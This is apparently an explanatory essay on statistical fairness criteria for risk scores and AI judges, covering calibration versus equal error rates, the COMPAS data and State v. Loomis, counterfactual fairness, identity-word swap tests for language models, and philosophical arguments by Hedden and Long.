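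An audit that finds more false positives for one group doesn't by itself show that an AI judge reacts to the group label. If the judge is calibrated within groups and the base rates differ, the theorem guarantees some imbalance unless the judge's forecasts are perfect. Training the judge to ignore the label can't be expected to remove that imbalance. Passing the edit test also doesn't show that the judge's error rates are equal across groups.

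Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are an expected result of measuring risk accurately when groups have different distributions of risk. In the example, more men than women score above the cutoff, and 60% of the people with those scores are not arrested again. So the men get more false alarms, even though the score means the same thing for both sexes.

Perfect prediction is an unrealistic exception for forecasts of rearrest, because people with identical files go on to have different outcomes. It is more realistic for a judge that grades proofs. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on chance, so a judge that was always right would achieve calibration, equal error rates and edit invariance at once. The approximate version of the theorem implies that a nearly perfect judge can come close to all three. The theorems therefore restrict forecasts about people much more than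 the grading of work with a definite answer.

### Equal error rates at a chosen cutoff

Calibration and equal error rates can coexist if they apply to different things. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require the score to be calibrated within groups but require equal error rates only from the yes-or-no decision made by comparing the score with a cutoff. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group and a cutoff of 50%.

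| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 350 | 280 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 150 | 180 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 150 | 120 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 350 | 420 |
| Score of people flagged | 70% | 61% |
| Score of people not flagged | 30% | 22% |

Each score matches the rearrest rate among the people who receive it, and both error rates are 30% in each group. This is consistent with the theorems. Precision is 70% in one group and 61% in the other, as Chouldechova's identity requires when the error rates are equal. People with a new arrest have an average score of 58% in the first group and 49% in the second, so the score itself still fails one of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions.

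The method works only for some cutoffs. In each group, the people flagged must have a rearrest rate at or above the cutoff, and the others must have a rate below it. If the court in the example used a cutoff of 65%, it would no longer flag anyone in the second group, because a calibrated score for those people is 61%. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data make these conditions easier to meet.

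To build such a score, they start from the most accurate one available and find the equal error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss. Then, within each group, they move some people to different scores, partly at random, while preserving calibration. When they applied this method to the COMPAS scores with a cutoff of 54%, the racial gap in error rates disappeared and the scores remained calibrated.

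But this solution gives up edit invariance. The adjustment depends on a person's group, so changing the group can change the score. It also loses some accuracy. Because of the random step, two people with the same group and the same file can get different scores. Error rates may also become unequal again if someone uses a different cutoff from the one the developer planned for.

Reich and Vijaykumar also tested the method on lending, using US survey data to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate score would have approved 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less. The adjusted score would have approved 73% of each group. A score fitted without the sensitive facts would have approved only 60% and 52%, so leaving those facts out reduced approvals for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

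### Sex-neutral scores in Broward County

Northpointe offers a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The county's scores were sex-neutral, like the blind forecast in the rearrest example, which was too high for women and too low for men.

In the Broward records, women were also rearrested less often than men with similar scores. ProPublica estimated that police rearrested 61.2% of high-scoring men within two years, but only 47.5% of high-scoring women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among people with a score of 7, the rearrest rate was below 50% for women and above 60% for men. Women with a 7 were about as likely to be rearrested as men with a 5, and this two-point gap held across the range of scores.

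Published accounts nevertheless disagree about whether COMPAS is calibrated by sex. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that it is, but also quotes a finding that COMPAS places too many women in high-risk groups. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reported early evidence of predictive bias by gender, but not by race, for COMPAS and a federal risk tool.

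The Broward County data show that COMPAS scores there were not calibrated by sex. COMPAS might still be calibrated by sex where courts use the women's version.

The mistake in ProPublica's two-year sample is unlikely to explain the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel published their analysis before Barenstein found the mistake, so their rearrest rates may be too high. But the extra recidivists would create a gap between the sexes only if they were disproportionately men. ProPublica's figures of 61.2% and 47.5% come from a survival analysis, which counts each person only for as long as the records follow them, so it doesn't need two full years of records for everyone.

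A court that detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would hold women who were no more likely to be rearrested than the men it released with a score of 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety. They add that some judges reportedly already discount women's scores mentally.

### State v. Loomis

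In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a defendant's challenge to the state's use of sex-specific risk scores. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison somebody. The trial judge still mentioned them when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in confinement followed by five under supervision.

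Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe keeps its method secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. He also claimed a right to a sentence based on him as an individual, and he objected to the use of gender. The court rejected all three arguments, though it limited how judges may use the scores. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without them.

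The court reasoned that a tool that takes gender into account is more accurate, because men reoffend at a higher rate than women. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on his gender, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The accuracy argument is essentially the case for calibration within groups. Loomis had an interest in opposing it, since taking sex into account tends to raise men's scores. It also tends to lower the scores of women with similar records, as the Broward figures suggest it should.

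Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Loomis relied only on due process, so the court did not decide whether sex-specific scores violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court also required warnings to accompany COMPAS scores and cited ProPublica's investigation. One warning is that researchers have questioned, in some studies, whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have limited means of evaluating the tool and tend to anchor on its scores.

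### Arrests are an imperfect record of offending

The outcome in the Broward figures is a new arrest, but many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, comparisons between the groups can be misleading.

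Corbett-Davies and Goel say that this does happen with race. Black and white people who commit the same offence often have different chances of arrest, especially for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate how likely minority defendants are to reoffend.

Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that their files are otherwise identical. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. A judge that forecasts those rates is calibrated for rearrest within both groups. But anyone who reads its forecasts as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that the first group is twice as dangerous as the second. The right forecast of reoffending is 40% for everyone, and a judge that gave it would pass the edit test. Calibration and edit invariance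 conflict here only because the judge forecasts rearrest instead of reoffending.

A calibration check can't reveal this problem if it uses the same arrest records. Comparing error rates doesn't help either, because those records also determine who counts as a false positive. This objection applies to both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures.

Developers often try to reduce the bias by predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe measure offending more evenly across groups. But these arrests are harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

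A score can also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. Barenstein cites evidence that COMPAS scores sometimes guide bail decisions, and that longer detention before trial affects whether people reoffend. A defendant's later record may therefore partly reflect a bail decision that the score influenced.

The same caution applies to sex. The Broward data don't show how much of the gap in rearrest rates between men and women with the same score comes from women committing fewer offences and how much, if any, comes from police being less likely to arrest them.

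## Counterfactual fairness and swapping group words in a text

A demographic edit can change "Black" to "white" in a file without changing the arrest record. But if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a white person who behaved the same way might have had a shorter record. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with every difference that would have made to the rest of the file. Some researchers also use the name for the test of whether a score stays the same after a demographic edit, but a score can pass either test and fail the other.

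### How to compute the counterfactual

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a causal model. It contains observed facts, such as a person's group *A* and the rest of the file *X*, and background factors *U*, which none of the observed facts cause. Equations describe how each observed fact arises from the others and from *U*. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with group *a* and file *x*,

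P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other group *a′*. Here *Ŷ*(*a′*) is the prediction after the model has set the group to *a′* and recalculated the file. Both sides describe the same actual person, so the definition doesn't compare that person with somebody else who happens to have the same file.

As an example, suppose race affects how heavily police patrol the place where a person lives, and patrols affect how many arrests go on the person's record. Let *A* be 1 for the heavily policed group and 0 for the other group. If *P* is the amount of extra policing and *X* is the number of recorded arrests, the equations are

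*P* = 2*A*
*X* = *U* + *P*.

*U* is the number of arrests the person would have under ordinary policing, and it has the same distribution in both groups. Take someone in the heavily policed group with five arrests. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors. Extra policing accounts for two of the five arrests, so *U* is 3.
2. Set the group to the other value, so that *A* is 0.
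3. Recompute everything the group affects. *P* falls to 0 and *X* falls to 3.

In a model with random elements, the first step gives a probability for each possible value of *U*, and the last step gives a range of possible files.

### Two scores that each pass one test

We can score this person's risk in two ways. The record score is 10% for each recorded arrest, whatever the person's group. For the adjusted score, we first subtract the two arrests that extra policing adds to the record of anyone in the heavily policed group, then give 10% for each remaining arrest.

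| | Group in the file | Arrests in the file | Record score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual file | Heavily policed | 5 | 50% | 30% |
| After a demographic edit | Other | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Causal counterfactual | Other | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The record score is edit-invariant but not counterfactually fair, because the person would have scored 30% in the other group. The adjusted score is counterfactually fair but not edit-invariant. Under it, five arrests count more against a person from a lightly policed group, because more of those arrests reflect the person's own conduct.

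Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A linear forecast of accidents from car colour alone is not counterfactually fair, but adding race as an input makes it so, because the weight on race cancels the effect of race on colour.

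Which of the two scores in the policing example is calibrated within groups depends on the outcome being predicted. Suppose the chance that somebody commits a serious offence is 10% for each arrest they would have had under ordinary policing. The adjusted score is then right for everyone, while the record score is 20 points too high for the heavily policed group. Now suppose the outcome is any new arrest and the extra policing continues, so the chance is 10% for each arrest on record. In that case the record score is right for everyone, and the adjusted score is 20 points too low for the heavily policed group.

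A score can therefore be both calibrated and counterfactually fair if it predicts serious offences, but not if it predicts new arrests. In this model, a counterfactually fair score depends only on *U*, so it has the same distribution in both groups, which is called demographic parity. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so both conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal, as they are for serious offences but not for new arrests.

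Kusner and colleagues resolve the conflict by rejecting the outcome as a target. They argue that if group membership changes the outcome, decisions should rest on predictors of the outcome that group membership does not affect. To measure how much accuracy this loses, they used records of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. The typical error was 0.873 with all these inputs and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair versions had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% higher than the most accurate model.

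### Uncertain causal models

The policing example is easy because its equations are known. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, data cannot fully confirm such equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Different sets can give the same person different counterfactual files.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the usual models often get the counterfactuals wrong. These models assume that background factors are unrelated to group among the people in the data. For law school applicants, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would look on average like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied as women, especially in the 1950s, when many women could not easily go to university. The assumption also penalises unusual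 achievement. Someone who manages to apply despite a disability that halves their study time is probably exceptional, but the model's counterfactual version of them is an average applicant without the disability.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor built to be counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity in the data, even if the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, they argue, the predictor achieves only demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, go further and claim that the two conditions are practically equivalent, because a trivial change makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this, and a simple case supports the objection. A lender could score one group by ability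 to repay and hand out the same set of scores at random in the other group. This would satisfy demographic parity, because the two groups' scores would have the same distribution, but it would not be counterfactually fair, because most people's scores would change if their group did.

### Swapping identity words

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to models that read text. They studied a classifier that estimates whether an internet comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their test swaps such identity words and requires

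|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *ε*,

where *x* is a comment, *x′* is any swapped version, *f* is the classifier's score and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. With *ε* set to zero, this is edit invariance. Garg and colleagues call it counterfactual token fairness and note that they change words in a text, not anybody's actual identity, so they need no model of how a person's life would have differed.

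Garg and colleagues make an exception for swaps that change the right label. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a good classifier should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. Somebody has to decide which pairs are asymmetric, and the answer can vary with the task and the audience. As a rough rule, Garg and colleagues expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments than among toxic ones.

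The exception was hard to build into training. When Garg and colleagues penalised the classifier for scoring swapped comments differently, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 14 percentage points to 0.2. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the new classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity words that the old one had caught, and 27 of those had asymmetric counterfactuals. It caught only 20 that the old one had missed. Applying a weaker penalty to harmless comments alone didn't solve the problem. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 24 points to 3, because the classifier had learned to treat the identity words as near-synonyms in all comments.

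Equal scores can also both be wrong. Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word on their list with the same placeholder, which guarantees equal scores for texts that differ only in those words. The classifier then gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% chance of being toxic.

### Whether the text causes the label

A developer who can't produce good edited copies of a text might instead compare scores across groups in ordinary data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right comparison depends on how the labels arose. They consider a predictor whose output would stay the same if a factor such as the writer's sex were different and the text changed with it. When the factor is a person's group, this property is counterfactual fairness.

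In some tasks the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In others the label causes the text, as when a film critic first forms an opinion and then writes a review to match the star rating. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor must leave a different pattern in the data in each case:

- If the label causes the text, scores must be independent of group among cases with the same label, which amounts to equal error rates.
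- If the text causes the label, and group and label are linked only through the text or a common cause, scores must have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

How the researchers collected the data matters too. If the text causes the label but the link between group and label comes only from which cases entered the dataset, the first pattern can apply instead.

The same reasoning applies to AI judges. A judge that predicts the mark a teacher will give an essay is predicting an effect of the text, while one that estimates the chance of a disease from a patient's description of symptoms is predicting a cause of the text. Penalizing differences in average score between groups might suit the essay judge but could be a mistake for the medical one, particularly if the disease is more common in one group.

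Veitch and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon clothing reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Training with the penalty that matched the direction of cause made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When the label caused the text, penalising overall differences instead made the model more sensitive. Even with the correct penalty, a predictor can show the right pattern across a dataset and still react to the factor in individual cases.

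### When counterfactual fairness coincides with calibration

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend this result to calibration. Call the part of the file that the group doesn't affect the neutral part. In simple models of the kind they study, a counterfactually fair score can use only the neutral part. Their theorem concerns the paths in a causal diagram along which one fact carries information about another:

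- Counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity exactly when no such path connects the neutral part with the group.
- It coincides with equal error rates exactly when every such path between the neutral part and the group runs through the outcome.
- It coincides with calibration exactly when every such path between the group and the outcome runs through the neutral part.

The condition for calibration is that, once the neutral part of the file is known, the group adds no information about the outcome. Anthis and Veitch match each case to a common flaw in data.

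| Why group and outcome are linked in the data | Example | Counterfactual fairness coincides with |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recording the outcome | Police record more of one group's offences, though both groups offend equally | Demographic parity |
| The outcome affects who is in the data | Illness and social status both affect who gets a laboratory test, and only tested people are included | Equal error rates |
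| Other facts affect who is in the data | Finances and group both affect who becomes a bank's customer, and only customers are included | Calibration |

Calibration here has the weaker meaning that researchers use for COMPAS scores, which need not be probabilities. Converting the scores to probabilities keeps them counterfactually fair, because the same conversion applies to both groups.

Whether calibration and counterfactual fairness conflict therefore depends on why the groups' outcomes differ in the data. They don't conflict in the bank example. In the policing example, counterfactual fairness conflicts with calibration for recorded offences but not for actual offences, which are equally common in both groups. In the laboratory example, the groups' base rates differ among the people tested, so by Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, an evaluator can't have both calibration and equal error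 rates unless its predictions are perfect.

Anthis and Veitch also argue that counterfactual fairness can appear to reduce accuracy because the test data are biased. They added an invented group to US census records and corrupted its recorded outcomes. On the corrupted data, the counterfactually fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary one. On clean data, the fair predictor was more accurate than the ordinary one, at 82.0% against 80.3%.

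These results assume that the group does not affect the outcome itself, and that any link between them comes from flaws like those in the table. If being a man makes somebody more likely to offend, the theorem does not apply to the rearrest example. The conflict with calibration then remains for offending as well as for arrests, even with a better record of offences.

### Can counterfactual fairness make everyone worse off?

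*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest mathematical argument against using counterfactual fairness to design decisions. Its example is a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which in turn affect both scores and preparation for college. The people judging the college's policy all want more graduates and don't object to a more diverse student body, but they give diversity different weights.

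Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible population and under mild technical conditions, all these people would reject a counterfactually fair policy in favour of the same alternative. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternative produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. The theorem is about people's preferences between policies, so it doesn't prove that every racial group would be worse off under a counterfactually fair one. But Nilforoshan and colleagues warn that the rules may harm the groups they are meant to protect.

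In the college example, counterfactual fairness requires a lottery if applicants might have had any test score had their race been different. The highest chance of admission that any applicant has must equal the average chance across all of that applicant's counterfactual scores. None of those chances can be higher than the applicant's own, so they must all equal it. The same reasoning applies to every other applicant, so the college has to admit everyone with the same probability.

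The proof depends on the counterfactual scores being unpredictable. If race changed every score by the same number of points, the college could use cutoffs that differed by that number and still be counterfactually fair. The policing example works because extra policing adds exactly two arrests to every record. If it added a random number, so that any record could have been any other, the only counterfactually fair rule based on group and record would give everyone the same score. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant effects the exception in practice.

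A rule that bars only some effects of race can sometimes avoid the lottery. Kusner and colleagues allow for such rules. Their example is a version of a well-known case at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive courses. If people regard the choice of course as the applicant's own, a fair predictor may use it. But in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, the college still had to use a lottery when the rule barred only the influence of unequal opportunities on test scores.

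Anthis and Veitch's argument answers the objection when the outcome data are biased, but it has less force in the college example, where unequal opportunities really did leave some applicants less prepared. Kusner and colleagues argue instead from long-run effects. Giving women fairer access to business loans might look costly to a bank at first, but it could gradually weaken the prejudice that makes their businesses less likely to succeed. Nilforoshan and colleagues' model leaves out such effects.

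A college that admits people on test scores alone passes the edit test, so the lottery result is not evidence against the edit test. But the best policies in Nilforoshan and colleagues' model use a separate cutoff for each group, and such policies generally fail the edit test.

### What it means to change someone's race

Some critics doubt that the causal counterfactual makes sense for race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to diagrams that show race as a separate item with arrows leading to income, schooling and arrests. In their view, such social facts are part of what it is to belong to a race in a given society. If so, we can't change race separately and then see how those facts would change in response.

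Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with Bob, an imaginary Black defendant whom a court has rated as high risk. The counterfactual white Bob might have white parents, or his parents might have had white parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Each version of Bob could have a different arrest record, and no data can show which version is the right counterfactual.

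Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. They think denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive, because it would make it hard to say that race leads to unfair treatment. This is a good reason to keep causal language, but it doesn't settle which specific changes to include.

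*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) avoids much of the problem by changing only how race is perceived at a specified time. An employer can ask what would have happened if a recruiter had perceived the applicant as white when opening the application. Qualifications gained earlier stay the same, so the employer can use them instead of choosing by lottery.

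The estimated effect of race depends heavily on the point at which perceived race is changed. Rahmattalabi and Xiang used records of police stops and a statistical model to estimate how officers would have treated the same drivers had they perceived them as white or as Black. Being perceived as Black raised the estimated chance of arrest by 8.2 percentage points when the change came before the decision to search, but by 3.9 points when it came only at the arrest decision. The later starting point treats the search and its findings as given, even if race influenced the decision to search.

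A demographic edit changes the person's perceived group at the latest possible point, when the judge reads the finished file. Fawkes and colleagues agree that to ask what would happen if an applicant's sex were different at the moment of application, it is correct to change only that fact. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection therefore has less force against the edit test, which doesn't require an account of how the person's whole life would have differed. But the test can detect only the judge's own reaction to the word, not discrimination by the police officers and employers whose decisions shaped the file.

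Rahmattalabi and Xiang also claim that causal versions of calibration and equal error rates don't conflict. They compare the same people in two imagined worlds, one where everyone is perceived as Black and one where everyone is perceived as white. If perception has no effect on outcomes, the two worlds have equal base rates, which removes the usual source of conflict. But real groups can still have different base rates, so a judge can meet these causal conditions and still be miscalibrated within those groups.

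### Different cues give different results

A tester can change the perceived race in a text by writing "Black", using a name more common among Black people, or rewriting the text in African American English. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared how explicit labels, first names, dialect and earlier conversations with users from a group changed three language models' answers to requests for medical, salary and legal advice.

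If every cue conveyed race and little else, different cues for the same group should have similar effects. Tonneau and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.66 between the changes that different cues for the same group produced, and about 0.98 between the changes for Black and white users when the type of cue was the same. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it indicated. Because correlations can miss a constant difference between groups, the researchers also compared the groups' average answers, and the differences again depended on the cue. On legal questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

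One reason is that models often don't pick up the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label, about 15% from dialect, 5% to 12% from names and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Cues also change other features of a prompt. Adding an earlier conversation raised the reading level by four to five school grades, and reading level affected the answers independently of race.

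These models gave advice rather than scoring answers, and they could reply only with yes, no or a number, so the effects may differ in size for AI judges. But the problem applies to any edit test. A judge that gives the same score to "Emily" and "Lakisha" may have ignored race, or it may not have connected the names with race, in which case it could still react to an explicit label. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users produce and controlling for whatever else each cue changes. If the results differ between cues, a tester can report how the judge reacts to a name or a dialect, but not a single figure for how it reacts to race.

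## Whether it is fair to judge an individual by group statistics

A forecast can be accurate and still seem unfair to the person it is about. In the rearrest example, a judge that gives the man 30% and the woman 10% is calibrated within both groups, but the man may object that he is being judged by what other men have done. If the judge gives them both 20%, the woman may object that it has doubled its estimate of her risk to ignore her sex. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires calibration within groups, and about the older question of whether anyone may raise or lower an estimate about a person because of that person's group.

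### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which of the proposed conditions of fairness it breaks. If a perfectly fair predictor can break a condition, fairness doesn't require that condition. Hedden is concerned with individuals being treated unfairly because of their group. An interviewer who marks an applicant down for poor eye contact may be unfair, but usually not because of the applicant's group.

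In his example, everybody receives a random coin and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the room, and nobody could expect another predictor to do as well. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

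| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 75%, 8 labelled 12.5% | 10 labelled 60%, 10 labelled 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people with heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people with tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

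The base rates are equal, yet the predictor breaks ten of the eleven conditions that Hedden collected from research on fairness, including equal error rates and equal precision. This happens because the coins in room A are easier to predict. The predictor can't break the eleventh condition, calibration within groups, because a label of 75% means the same in either room.

Hedden argues that even if people won or lost money on these predictions, the predictor wouldn't be unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. This is his reply to the objection that a prediction can't be unfair until somebody acts on it. He also gives a version without coins, in which a predictor gives each person's true probability of any real behaviour and people are assigned to rooms at random. Past injustice may explain why some of them have high scores, but the predictor is still not unfair to them on the basis of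 their room.

This counts against the other ten conditions but does not show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden argues briefly that it does. If calibration fails, the same score is stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another, which he thinks amounts to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that this argument may support only the weaker condition that each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group. Whether that rate also equals the score is a matter of accuracy.

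The coin predictor passes the edit test too, because changing somebody's room doesn't change the label. To make the two demands conflict, Hedden removes the labels. Suppose we know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A predictor must then use the room to be calibrated within both. Hedden would first look for more information. If there is none, he thinks that either some unfairness is unavoidable or fairness doesn't require both calibration and blindness to the group. In the second case he is inclined to give up blindness, though he gives no separate argument for this. He acknowledges that nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and that a history of oppression is one reason people want a judge to ignore race.

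In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that making a prediction by reading a coin's label differs morally from making most forecasts about people. The label is a fact about that one coin, but a forecast of rearrest is based on the records of other people who resemble the defendant. Such forecasts may therefore have to meet fairness requirements that the coin predictions don't.

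Hedden's version without coins partly answers this, but it assumes that the predictor knows each person's true probability, which court files don't contain. In the rearrest example, 30% is the rate among men with a certain record. A man who receives that forecast also belongs to other groups, such as people of his age or from his town, where the rate may be 15% or 50%. Calibration within each sex means that a score has the same meaning on average for men and women, but the score may still be wrong for a particular man.

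### Miscalibration as a hidden double standard

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a fuller argument for calibration, which starts from decisions. Suppose a court detains anyone whose probability of rearrest is above a cutoff. Let *a* be the harm of detaining somebody who would not be rearrested, and *b* the harm of releasing somebody who would be, each compared with the correct decision. Detention is then the better choice, in expectation, when the probability is above

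*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If needless detention is three times as bad as a mistaken release, the cutoff is 75%. Long doesn't insist on this formula, because needless detention may violate rights that courts should not trade against other people's safety in this way. His argument assumes only that a cutoff reflects how seriously the court takes each kind of mistake.

If mistakes are equally bad for members of both groups, a fair court uses the same cutoff for risk of rearrest for both. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for black defendants, and a court that didn't know this detained everyone with an 8. Each white defendant detained at that score would have a 20% chance of being detained needlessly, and each black defendant a 40% chance. The court would in effect be using a lower cutoff for black defendants, as if needlessly detaining them mattered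 less. Long concludes that when the cutoffs are right, fairness requires calibrated scores.

The blind forecast of 20% has the same effect on women. A court with a cutoff of 15% would detain every woman with the record in the example, although their true risk is 10%.

Long's argument depends on the court taking the scores at face value. A court that knew about the miscalibration could correct for it with separate cutoffs. Long also allows that different cutoffs may be right where mistakes do more harm to one group, in which case miscalibrated scores could produce the right decisions by accident. So his argument applies best when the user of a score treats it as a probability without checking it, as a program that acts on a model's output does.

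### The student who got the wrong grade

Long rejects the rival demand for equal false positive rates. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course, where each paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's B grades are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
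| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as a student in section 1 who deserved an A. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way in section 1. The general argument has three premises:

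1. A higher false positive rate in someone's group gives that person no reason to wish to be in another group.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that the difference is unfair to them.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, the difference alone is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long strengthens the case by supposing that the teacher grades section 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs, of which only 75% are correct. The false positive rate in section 1 is then 15%, still far below 40%, but Filbert should now prefer to stay in section 2.

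The first premise holds only if the teacher would grade a paper the same way in either section. If the teacher instead knows that section 2 has more B papers and marks down its borderline papers, a B might become equally reliable in both sections. But Filbert would then have reason to wish he were in section 1, where the same paper might have received an A. The man who gets 30% in the rearrest example has a similar reason, because his forecast would have been 10% if his file had said "woman". Long's argument therefore answers complaints about unequal error rates when the evaluator has edit invariance, but not when it becomes calibrated by using the person's group. The argument also doesn't show that such an evaluator is unfair, since a reason to prefer another group may not always amount to a fair complaint.

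Long also argues that equalising false positive rates would lead to bad recommendations. If a programme gave money to people with a high risk of rearrest, equalising the rates would mean raising the cutoff for black defendants, who have the higher false positive rate in the COMPAS data, and giving money to fewer of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a developer could also equalise the rates by making the scores worse. In their model of violent rearrest, they blurred the differences between low-risk and high-risk black defendants until the group's false positive rate fell to that of white defendants, which left the scores for black defendants barely better than random.

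People may find equal false positive rates attractive because they resemble a fair lottery. In one of Long's cases, organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, but must leave out 30. Fairness requires giving each person the same 20% chance of exclusion, so eligible men and women are excluded at the same rate. A court can't run such a lottery because it doesn't know who will be rearrested. Long accepts that false positive rates can still matter indirectly. A community where many harmless people are in jail may suffer more from each further mistake, which would be a reason for a higher cutoff there.

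### Doubts about whether fairness requires calibration

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with ordinary hiring. People don't usually think that a lack of calibration makes an employer unfairly biased, and it is hard to see why algorithms should meet a stricter standard. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes a narrower argument that applies only to miscalibration caused by different base rates.

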